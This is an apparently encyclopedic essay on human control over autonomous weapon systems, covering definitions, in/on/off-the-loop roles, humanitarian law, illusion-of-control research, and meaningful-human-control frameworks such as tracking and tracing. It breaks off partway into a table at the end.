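# Human control and the illusion of control over armed autonomous systems

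## Armed autonomous systems and the points at which people decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors scan the surroundings, its software compares the readings with a target profile (the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target), and a match triggers an attack. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, to discuss whether these weapons need their own rules. They have not settled the question, and in November 2026 the treaty's members gave their expert group two more years, A News reported. Most of the governments involved accept that people should keep some control over these weapons, but they disagree about what that requires.

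### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is defined by its function. It need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence, and a fixed rule such as firing at anything that approaches faster than a set speed is enough. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, traces the main difficulty to the fact that the surroundings trigger the weapon. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

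The crew of a remotely piloted drone know what they are attacking because they choose the target themselves. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, sit in a ground station, perhaps on another continent, watch the drone's video and fire its missiles. Distance and autonomy are separate properties. The same drone would become an autonomous weapon if engineers added software that picks out vehicles and fires missiles at them.

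A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action, while a person formally decides. It may search hours of drone video for vehicles, rank them and put a list on an officer's screen. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, does not class a system as autonomous if it detects a target but leaves the decision to engage to an operator, even though some of its functions have a degree of autonomy. The same software could be part of an autonomous weapon if its output went to a launcher instead of a screen.

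Whether a borderline weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether the operator or the weapon selected the target. Suppose a scout reports a column of tanks, an operator sends a missile against that column, and the missile homes in on one of the tanks. Under *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, the missile is semi-autonomous because the operator selected a "specific target group". If the operator instead sends it against any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, the missile selects the target and is autonomous. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva expert group made the same distinction in September 2026, between a formation that the attackers have themselves identified and a class of objects from which the system chooses.

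The American and Geneva definitions may still diverge over weapons with more than one mode. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons covers those meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. The chair in Geneva explained that the definition there depends on what a weapon can do, and the group did not adopt proposals to classify systems by their purpose or primary function. A gun with an automatic mode that its owners intend to leave off could therefore be classified differently under the two definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap, now that the Pentagon is pushing artificial intelligence into weapons.

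### One attack, step by step

Armed forces divide an attack into stages in various ways. Six steps are enough here, and an invented case will show them.

Rockets are landing on a town, and a commander sets the aim by ordering her staff to stop them. A drone searches the valley the rockets came from and finds several warm, vehicle-sized objects under trees. The next step is to identify them. One is a truck with launch tubes, another is a farm lorry, and the rest are too well hidden to tell. Someone must now decide whether to strike the launcher, with what, and when, given that a farmhouse stands sixty metres away. Once fired, the missile takes perhaps a minute to arrive. The staff then assess whether the launcher is out of action and whether the blast hurt anyone in the house, and they may have to choose whether to strike again.

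A machine can take over any of the middle steps, and which ones it takes over affects what people call it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that delegates in Geneva argued at length about whether the definition should include "identify" beside "select and engage". The later draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), includes all three verbs. If a weapon must do all three alone to qualify, a missile that selects and engages targets from among objects soldiers have already identified might not qualify.

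People can act at five points in such an attack, and they know different things at each.

| Point | What a person can settle there | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which sensor patterns count as a launcher; whether the weapon has a radio link and an abort command | The war, the valley and the farmhouse |
| Planning | The area, the hours, the type of target, the choice of weapon | What will be in the area when the weapon gets there |
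| Activation | Whether to start now, given the latest reports | Which object the weapon will strike, if it selects for itself |
| Approval | Whether to strike this truck | What changes before impact |
| Flight | Whether to break off or divert | Whatever the video feed does not show |

The engineer who builds the target profile early on may affect more attacks than any operator, because every copy of the weapon uses that profile, but the engineer knows nothing about the place where a particular attack will happen. The operator who watches the missile fly comes late in the process and knows the most about the target, but has only a minute to act.

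People also need equipment to approve a strike or intervene. Puscas describes the human–machine interface (the screens, buttons and software between operator and weapon) as the physical link through which people monitor and override a system. When the weapon is far away, operators have no other view of the scene. If the display marks a truck as a launcher and leaves out a nearby farmhouse, the operator approves the strike without considering the farmhouse.

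### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop can stop an attack under way, and a person off the loop plays no part once the system is activated.

The American Javelin anti-tank missile has a person in the loop. The gunner finds a tank in a thermal sight, locks the missile's seeker on to it and fires. The missile then steers itself and nobody can call it back, but the gunner chose the tank. A person can therefore choose the target even when much of what follows is automated.

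The usual example of the on-the-loop position is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode it detects a fast-approaching object, calculates whether the object threatens the ship and, if so, opens fire. The crew watch and can order it to hold fire. A missile that skims the sea leaves them only seconds, which is why the gun is automated. The US Department of Defense calls such a system an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" and classes it as autonomous because it needs no further input to engage.

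Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, operates with its user off the loop, meaning that soldiers do not approve its final dive. They launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there for hours, and when its seeker picks up a radar signal that fits its profile, it dives on the source and explodes. The soldiers choose the area, the moment of launch and the kind of target, so "off the loop" is a poor name if it suggests that nobody decided anything.

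The three labels describe how a weapon is used, so the same weapon can have different labels at different times. The crew of a Phalanx, for example, can switch it to a mode in which it waits for their order to fire, which puts them in the loop. The labels show only where a person comes in the sequence, not what the person has seen or how long they had to think.

### The three rules an attacker must apply

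International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds people. The duties in an attack fall on those who plan it, decide on it and carry it out, and they cannot transfer those duties to the weapon. Three of its rules matter most.

- Distinction: attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Never direct an attack at other civilians or at civilian objects.
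- Proportionality: do not attack a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to check what the target is, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

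All three depend on the facts of the moment. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house may qualify while enemy soldiers occupy it, but it becomes a civilian object again when they leave, even though it looks the same to a camera. Similarly, since the drone last passed, the rocket launcher's crew may have abandoned it, or a family from the town may have taken shelter beside it.

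Proportionality is difficult in a different way. The commander has to weigh the people in the farmhouse against the value of disabling the launcher, and the two have no common unit. That value also changes, because a launcher about to fire on the town matters more than an empty one heading to the rear. Boulanin and colleagues argue that such assessments require values and interpretation, whereas an autonomous weapon works from stored target profiles and sensor readings. Statistical tools can inform the judgement, for instance by estimating how far a blast will reach, but Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts believe such tools cannot replace it.

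Timing makes this harder for autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack begins at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. Others date the attack from when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the attack begins at activation, the person who launches a Harpy must judge in advance every strike it might make over the following hours, and that judgement is sound only while its assumptions hold. The duty to call off an attack also depends on timing, since a person can act on new facts only if the facts arrive in time and the weapon still accepts an order.

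Experts disagree about whether better technology could remove the problem. Some participants at the workshop behind the study held that designers might one day build weapons that cope with changing and ambiguous situations, and that users would then need less control during an attack. Others held that the law requires a person's judgement however good the weapon becomes. The central question is whether a machine could weigh lives against military advantage well enough, or whether the law reserves that task for people. Both groups agreed that, in practice, users should at least control the weapon's settings, the environment in which they use it, and the interaction between operator and machine.

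Armed forces often respond to concerns about control by saying that a person is present. The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it publicly, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But the doctrine describes a system with a human in the loop as one in which a human initiates actions. That is a looser standard than having a human approve each attack, and soldiers who launch a Harpy also initiate an action.

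A person who approves each target may still not be directing the machine. Two officers might each approve the strike on the launcher. One has watched the video, noticed the farmhouse and asked whether anyone is inside. The other has seen only a label, a set of coordinates and a button, with forty more targets waiting. The log shows the same approval for both, so other evidence is needed to tell whether a person at one of these points is directing the machine.

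## The difference between controlling a machine and believing that one does

Two officers approved the strike on the rocket launcher, one after studying the video and the other after glancing at a label. Only the first officer controlled the missile. If the target had been a school bus, that officer would have noticed and stopped the launch, while the second would still have approved it.

A person has effective control over a machine when its conduct depends on their informed intent, so that if they had wanted it to do something else, it would have done that instead. A crew does not control a gun that swings round to a second target when they order it to stop, even though its conduct changes with their intent. A person has nominal control when they have the official role or can press the button, but lack the knowledge, time or power to change the outcome. The illusion of control is the belief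 that nominal control is effective.

### Four conditions for effective control

The conditions for control follow from asking what could break the link between a person's intent and a machine's behavior. The first condition is that the person has formed an intent. A commander who switches on a defensive gun because a checklist calls for it, with no view about what it should spare, has no intent that the gun's behavior could match or contradict.

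The person must also know what the machine will do in its surroundings. Suppose a commander wants to destroy the launcher and spare the farmhouse, and her missile steers towards the hottest object in view. If she does not know this, or does not know that the farmhouse has a lit stove, she may hit the farmhouse instead.

The third condition is power, which requires a working radio link, an abort command and a machine that obeys it. Jamming can remove this power, and so can an organisation, for instance if a superior routinely overrules any operator who refuses a target. Finally, the person needs time to notice a problem, decide and send the order. If a missile arrives eight seconds after the alarm and the crew need twelve to understand what they are seeing, they cannot use the abort command in time.

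Control becomes nominal if any one of the four conditions is lost. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, summarises the usual elements in similar terms, as an informed decision, adequate information, a predictable and tested system, trained operators and a chance to intervene in time. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, likewise hold that control is more than the right to operate a system, and that people must understand its decisions and have effective means of intervention. Testing and training belong on such lists because they help people meet the four conditions.

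It is less clear how much a person must understand about the machine's inner workings. Schwarz describes a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, which researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It learned to rely on the background, because the wolves in its pictures tended to stand on snow and the dogs on grass. Someone who did not know this could not have foreseen that it would mistake a dog in the snow for a wolf. Operators may not need to understand the computation if testers have tried the system in conditions like those of its use. But Schwarz argues that more open and changeable surroundings call for more complex systems, whose behavior is harder to predict or understand. If so, the knowledge condition is hardest to meet where armed forces would most like help from such systems.

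Schwarz also raises the deeper problem that a weapon can shape its user's intent, because interfaces direct attention and narrow the options that people consider. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, adds to the effect. An operator may want to strike a truck only because the screen labels it a launcher, in which case the intent behind the strike depends on the machine. The operator therefore needs evidence independent of the label, such as the video, a scout's report or knowledge of the valley.

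### Four cases that test the definition

In a hypothetical case, a gun guards a base, and its operator has a red stop button that the installer forgot to connect. For a year the gun fires only at incoming rockets, the operator never has a reason to press the button, and every report on the gun is good. The operator could not have stopped the gun at any point that year. A working button would have produced the same record, so someone has to press the button to establish that it works. The operator could also have control without a direct connection to the gun, if the button lit a lamp in the next room and a technician there cut the power within a second.

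An officer approves every target on her screen without reading it, and today the target happens to be a real launcher. The strike is lawful and accurate. She has power, since the missile can't be fired without her click, and the launcher would have survived if she had wanted to spare it. But she has no informed intent about this launcher, and she would have approved a strike on a bus too. The definition requires informed intent because otherwise anybody with a working button would count as being in control. Her approval rate can't show whether she is in control, because a careful colleague who received only good targets would also have approved them all, and their decisions would differ only when a bad target appeared.

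Soldiers who lay a minefield have partial control over it. They choose the place, the date and the type of mine, so they control where the danger lies. They do not control who sets off a mine, because the fuse responds to pressure, whether from a soldier's boot or a child's. Their control also declines with time, because the mines stay live even though the war may end and the soldiers may no longer wish to kill anyone. A fence that keeps some people out, or a fuse that disables itself after thirty days, brings the results closer to what the soldiers intended. Whether they control the minefield therefore depends on which outcome is at issue and at what time.

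The same distinction applies to homing missiles. Suppose the crew of a patrol boat see and identify an enemy frigate, then fire a missile that locks on to it. Like the Javelin gunner, they control which target it attacks, because they could have chosen another or held their fire, but they do not control what happens during the flight. If a ferry crosses the missile's path and the seeker shifts to it, the crew's control extends only as far as their knowledge of how the seeker behaves with two ships in view. If they had fired towards an area of sea where a frigate was likely to be, the outcome would have depended much more on the target profile and much less on the crew.

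### What control is often confused with

Authority is the right to decide, which a captain keeps over a drone even when the enemy has jammed its radio link. A hacker who takes over the drone has control without authority. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Heather Roff, a researcher who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control over weapons, discusses how the military uses the word "control". In American doctrine, "positive control" means ensuring that forces carry out authorised instructions, and "negative control" means preventing unauthorised use. Both matter, but a force could achieve both while its commanders gave orders without knowing what their weapons would do.

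Approval, reliability and predictability do not by themselves give people control over a machine. An officer can approve an action with a click or a signature without ever reading her screen. A machine is reliable if it consistently does what its designers built it to do, so a mine that explodes under every footstep is perfectly reliable. Predictability is closer to control, since the knowledge condition requires people to foresee what a machine will do, but people can foresee something without being able to change it, as sailors do with the tide.

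People who had no control can still be held responsible. *Who is controlling whom?*, an experimental study of artificial intelligence in security decisions, warns that people who retain the final decision could become "moral scapegoats" for a system's mistakes. People can also be responsible for giving control away, as when a commander releases a weapon that she has not tried to understand.

In a harder case, a commander presses the launch key, unaware that a hidden timer would have launched the missile a moment later whatever she did. The launch did not depend on her, yet she chose it, and many people would hold her answerable. The dependence definition therefore cannot also serve as a theory of blame. Other accounts, such as tracking and tracing, address blame by requiring that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it.

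### Every weapon leaves the hand

Roff argues that people lose physical control of any weapon once they release it, from slings to nuclear missiles, and that engineers can only reduce the uncertainty about its effects. If control required a physical hold on the weapon until it struck, archers would never have had it. She adds that a preference for weapons that a person fires directly could favour an unguided bomb over a more accurate system that would do less harm. In her view, human control over weapons has always consisted of the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force.

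Control comes in degrees, and weapons differ greatly in how much is still undecided after the last human decision. An arrow flies for a few seconds towards a man the archer can see, while a loitering munition may circle for hours above roads its crew have never seen. The degree of control depends on which features of the outcome a person can still change, how late, and how dependably. If a stop order given ten seconds before impact works nineteen times in twenty, but one given two seconds before impact works only one time in three, its user has a good deal of control at ten seconds but little at two.

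Rules and processes have to meet the same test. A rule that confines attacks to one valley gives commanders control over the area only if the weapon actually stays inside it. Measuring control this way doesn't show how much is enough, which people have to decide by a moral or legal standard.

### When belief and control come apart

A person may have control and not believe it, or believe in control that is not there. The examples in this table are invented.

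| | Has control | Lacks control |
|---|---|---|
| Believes in it | A Javelin gunner identifies a tank, locks on to it and fires. | A ship's crew trust their power to make an automatic gun hold fire, but it fires sooner than they can react. |
| Does not believe in it | A planner thinks that a loitering munition "decides for itself", although it can search a village road only because she drew the area to include it. | The same gunner, having fired, sees a child run up to the tank and knows that he cannot call the missile back. |

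The gunner appears twice because he had control before he fired and lost it a moment later. In the second case he is helpless but under no illusion, since he knew before firing that he would have no second chance. Similarly, a crew who know they cannot stop their gun in time can keep it switched off near civilian traffic. The crew who trust their stop order may leave it on, relying on a safeguard that does not exist. The planner makes the opposite mistake. She thinks the outcome depends entirely on the munition, so she may draw its boundary carelessly, although the boundary is where she has most influence.

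People other than the operator can hold the mistaken belief. Suppose the ship's crew have learned in drills that their gun is too fast for them to intervene, but their admiral has not heard this and sends the ship into a crowded strait on the assumption that they can. At home, voters hear that a human is always in the loop and wrongly picture somebody examining each target.

Operators, commanders and the public can all overestimate human control over a weapon, but the effects differ. An operator who overestimates how well the stop button works may wait too long before acting, and a commander who makes the same mistake may send the weapon to the wrong place. If the public believes the crew has more control than it does, it may accept a weapon it would otherwise have opposed, then blame the crew when the weapon hits an airliner. Better training could correct the operator's belief without changing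 the commander's or the public's.

### Lottery tickets and disconnected buttons

The phrase "illusion of control" comes from psychology, where it has a narrower meaning. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that people would feel too confident in games of chance that had features of skilled activities, such as choice, competition, familiarity or involvement.

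*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known test. Office workers paid $1 each for lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the experimenter gave cards to another 26, each paired with someone who had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked the owners what price they would accept to sell their tickets back. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although choosing could not improve the odds.

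In another experiment, Langer tested the effect of involvement by having people learn the three numbers on their lottery ticket either over several days or all at once. She then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

A high asking price for a lottery ticket does not prove that its owner expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may have liked the player they chose, or feared they would regret selling a winning ticket. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, fixing their methods in advance, and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to succeed unless it improved their actual chances. In the first experiment, participants who chose their lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at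 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and those who received random numbers rated it at 5.45. In some later experiments, where participants looked for a prize hidden in one of several boxes, those who chose a box did rate their chances higher, but some of them had already believed that one box was luckier and chose it for that reason.

Others have had similar results. Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber tried to replicate the effect in four experiments and failed each time, according to their 1995 article, quoted in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, told 3,064 people that three boxes had equal chances of holding a prize. Of those who chose a box, 22.0% still gave the boxes unequal odds, as did 22.2% of those whose box was picked by a computer. Clark and Wohl reply that choice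 is only one of many factors that can lead people to believe more than chance is involved. Even so, Langer's lottery is weak evidence that operators will feel in control merely because a machine offers them a choice.

Controls that don't affect the outcome are closer to the military problem. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can provoke intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial they thought could reduce the gas panicked less, although the dial had no effect. Some slot machines have a button for stopping the reels, and gamblers can feel strongly that they caused a win by pressing it, even though the machine fixes the result when the reels start to spin. According to the blog post *Illusions of Control*, most building managers have deactivated the "close door" button in their lifts, but people still press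 it.

In these cases a label or an instruction is enough to mislead a sensible person. Events may then seem to confirm the belief, because the lift doors do eventually close. An operator with a disconnected stop button could be misled in the same way. She presses it, the gun stops firing a few seconds later because no rockets are left to shoot at, and she concludes that the button works.

People can also underestimate their control, like the planner in the table. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) reports this pattern in three studies of situations where people had a great deal of control. The result needs independent confirmation. The paper is listed on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers disclose who collected the data for papers they wrote with Gino and whether they intend to retract them.

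### The feeling of having done something

*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* defines the "sense of agency" as the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their consequences. The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tried to produce this feeling in people about an event they had not caused. They seated each of 51 students opposite a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Together the two moved a small board on top of a computer mouse to steer a cursor over a picture of about fifty objects. The student heard words through headphones, such as "swan", and on some trials the partner forced the cursor to stop on the swan.

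The students then rated how far they had intended each stop. Their ratings averaged 52% for forced stops, close to the 56% for stops they were free to make. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the forced stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. A thought that comes just before an event seems to help people feel that they intended it.

Only 27 to 40 of the experiment's ratings were usable at each timing, and a critic could argue that the students correctly felt their own hands contributing to a joint movement. If the effect is real, a display that shows a target one second before a weapon fires could make the operator feel that they caused a shot that would have happened anyway.

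Orders can weaken the feeling of control in people who carry them out. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock. Sometimes the agent chose freely and earned €0.05 for each shock, and sometimes she followed the commander's orders. A tone sounded after each key press, and the commander and agent each estimated the delay between the press and the tone. People tend to judge this delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so researchers treat longer estimates as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

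Agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed orders. They rated their responsibility at 89% when free and 41% under orders. Commanders rated theirs at 81.5%, but their estimates of the delay were almost the same whether they gave the orders or merely watched (477 and 475 milliseconds). By this indirect measure, they felt no more agency when directing the outcome than when watching. Their stated responsibility did not match their sense of time, so neither can simply be used as a measure of control.

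Military experience may alter these reactions. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared junior cadets with civilian students. The civilians had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed orders. The junior cadets showed no such difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. In a second study, senior cadets resembled the civilians, while privates resembled the junior cadets. Officer training may restore the sense of agency, but the studies compared different people rather than following the same cadets through their careers.

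None of this evidence measures what happens in a command post. The volunteers who gave shocks and the strangers they were paired with had all agreed to the procedure, and Caspar and colleagues note that ethical rules forbid experiments with real force or threats. Experiments with machine advisers are closer to the use of weapons but are also simplified. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, notes that most earlier work used short encounters and all-or-nothing dilemmas. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports on a simulated drone task that its designers did not intend as a model of real target identification.

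The laboratory work supports a modest claim about weapons, which is that people can feel that they caused events they did not cause, and can feel detached from events they did cause. It cannot establish how often this happens in combat, or whether fear and fatigue make it more common. An operator's sincere statement that she is in control is therefore weak evidence that she is. Better evidence would come from changing what she wants or knows and seeing whether the machine's behavior changes accordingly.

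## Meaningful human control and the responsibility it is meant to secure

Campaigners, philosophers and military researchers have tried to say what a person needs to control a weapon, beyond a formal role and a button to press. Most of them use the phrase "meaningful human control", where "meaningful" rules out control that is only nominal. A useful account should imply that the officer who approves every target without reading her screen is at fault, even on a day when every target is a real launcher. The accounts are also meant to help secure responsibility. If a weapon kills the wrong people, someone should have to answer for it, and it seems unfair to blame a person who could not have changed what happened.

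### From a slogan to a list of requirements

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. He runs Article 36, a British disarmament organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. He called for such control "over individual attacks", meaning adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack. Roff, who later worked with him, recalls in her article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that he privately called it a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. The phrase was vague enough to attract many governments, but it also caused confusion. Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), notes that the 2013 paper used it both for something Britain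 should ensure in every attack and for the threshold below which a weapon counts as fully autonomous and should not be developed.

A 2016 background paper by Article 36 starts from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The other is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the machine in any substantive sense. This describes the careless officer almost exactly. The paper then lists four elements of human control:

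- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand how it works;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate;
- human judgement and action while that information is still current, with a chance to intervene in time;
- accountability, both for the commander and for the wider system that produces the weapon and the information.

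The first three elements help people meet the conditions of knowledge, power and time. Accountability, by contrast, gives nobody power over a missile in flight, although people may take more care if they expect to answer for a strike.

A lenient inspector could still pass the careless officer, because her video feed, training certificate and abort button satisfy every item on the list. But Article 36's paper also requires that knowledge of the aim, the weapon and the surroundings be combined at some point in an informed judgement, and an officer who has not looked at the screen has not made one. The paper does not explain how an inspector could tell whether an officer had made such a judgement, and it acknowledges that each element still needs a standard for how much is enough.

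Control can also become nominal when a single decision covers too much. The law requires human judgement about each attack, but one attack may include several strikes on several objects. Article 36 worries that autonomous weapons will lead to a broader interpretation of "attack". If a commander may treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, she can authorise them all with one decision, even though she cannot know much about most of them. The paper argues that, for surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of operation make the outcome less predictable and so reduce control. People come and go during that time, and the commander may change her aims.

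Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), describe technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into outcomes. They argue that if the user's goal changes, the system has to follow the new one. A gun with a disconnected stop button would fail this test, because it would go on firing after its operator wanted it to stop. They also extend control to design and training before a war, attacks during it, and accountability afterwards. But they weaken the test by allowing timely intervention to come from "another system, process, or human". A device that cuts off a gun after ten rounds may be a good safeguard, but it doesn't help the crew stop the gun at the third round.

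Lawyers have objected that such lists require too much or add too little. A contributor to Just Security points out that a fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors, and still have meaningful human control. A definition that required people to see their targets would rule out ordinary air combat. An article for the Modern War Institute argues that the information element adds nothing new, because commanders already have a legal duty to gather information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. That seems right about the duty, but Article 36 is mainly concerned that the duty will weaken if commanders can apply it to ever larger attacks, and restating it does not prevent that.

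### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) approach the problem through the philosophy of free will. They start from the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked what control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza's answer was "guidance control", which requires that the process leading to the action respond to reasons and be the person's own.

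A man with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help someone lying in the street, yet be unable to go, because the process behind his behavior does not respond to that reason. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else planted in her. A person who knowingly decides an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin toss as her way of deciding, so she cannot blame the coin for the result.

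Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its displays and its operators together as a process through which people act. They require this process to respond to reasons, a condition they call tracking. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain why a true belief may fall short of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. He has, but you were watching a recording of last year's final, shown during a rain delay, in which he beat the same opponent. Your belief is true and reasonable, but it does not track the result, because you would have held it even if he had lost.

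Likewise, a targeting system tracks the presence of children only if it would register them when they were there and not when they were absent. It must also track people's reasons, so that its conduct changes when those reasons change. A long run of correct results does not prove that it does either, as the program that recognised wolves by the snow showed.

The requirement that the process be the person's own becomes a requirement that responsibility can be traced to a person. A drunk driver may be unable to control a car at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. For a machine, the system's conduct must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or uses it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, quotes this wording and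 applies the same framework to medicine.

Tracing can lead to different people depending on who had the chance to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. If the pilot neglects to find out whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, and then cannot prevent a crash, he may be responsible for that neglect. If he checked as well as he could, the designers, inspectors or mechanics he had to rely on may be responsible instead.

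The strike on the rocket launcher shows how both conditions work. Suppose software proposes the truck with launch tubes as a target, an officer approves the strike, and a missile flies to the truck.

1. List the reasons that matter. The commander wants the rockets to stop, and she wants the people in the farmhouse and the driver of the farm lorry to survive.
2. Ask whether the people and machines involved can detect the facts on which those reasons depend. The drone's camera picks up warm vehicles and the shape of tubes. It cannot see into the farmhouse, so a scout or an officer who has been watching the house has to supply that information.
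3. Change the facts. If the truck carried irrigation pipes, would the software or the officer notice? If a family had taken shelter beside it, would anyone hold fire?
4. Change the reasons. If the commander decided that she wanted to capture the launcher intact, would the officer hear of it before the missile left?
5. Look for a person who knew that the software could mistake pipes for tubes, and who also knew that they would have to answer for relying on it.

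With the careful officer, the strike tracks at least the facts that she can see or ask about, but with the careless one, the third step depends entirely on the software, and if the software confuses pipes with tubes, the farmer dies. Tracing can also fail, even when every form is signed. The engineer may know about the pipes but assume that officers examine each image, while the officer knows that she will answer for the strike but assumes that the engineers have fixed such problems. Nobody then has all the understanding that tracing requires.

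Tracking and tracing can nevertheless fail to reveal that an operator's control is only nominal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators instead of the operator's. Suppose that the software could tell pipes from tubes and spot a family beside a truck, and that a well-informed official had taken responsibility for using it. The strike could then satisfy both conditions even though the officer never looked at her screen. Other people would be in control of the strike, but she would not. To establish whether a particular person is in control, we have to ask whether the system tracks that person's reasons.

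Engineers usually think of control as a causal link between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts this with tracking, which depends on how much the machine's behavior changes with its controllers' reasons. The careless officer is causally linked to the machine, but the machine's behavior does not change with the officer's reasons.

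People may also disagree about which reasons the system should track. A commander might consider the loss of the farm lorry legitimate and a lawyer might not, so they would disagree about whether the strike was under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and add that a system can satisfy their conditions and still serve a bad purpose, so a strike under meaningful human control can still be wrong.

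### Three jobs for the person in control

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) by identifying three jobs for the human being.

A person must act as a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing them excessive harm. Machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes overall than soldiers do, an attentive person could still catch some of its mistakes.

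The person must also be what Amoroso and Tamburrini call an "accountability attractor", someone with enough control over the choice of target that a court could fairly hold them criminally responsible if the attack broke the law.

The third job, "moral agency enactor", is to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about life and death. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that soldiers must acknowledge even their enemies as persons. When a weapon chooses its own target, he says, there is in some sense nobody who decides whether that person should live or die. Susanne Burri, another philosopher, replies that such a weapon is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this misses the difference between checking that a target is legitimate and weighing the value of a human life. If they are right, adding a person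 to the process solves the problem only if that person actually considers the decision.

The careless officer fails at all three jobs. She would let the missile hit a school bus, and she makes no real decision about the people she approves for attack. She would attract blame after a mistake, but Amoroso and Tamburrini want control that makes that blame just.

They also argue that the right amount of control depends on the weapon and how people use it. *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), an earlier article by Amoroso and Tamburrini, adapts a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The table combines this scale with the uses that their 2021 article would permit.

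| Level | Who does what | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
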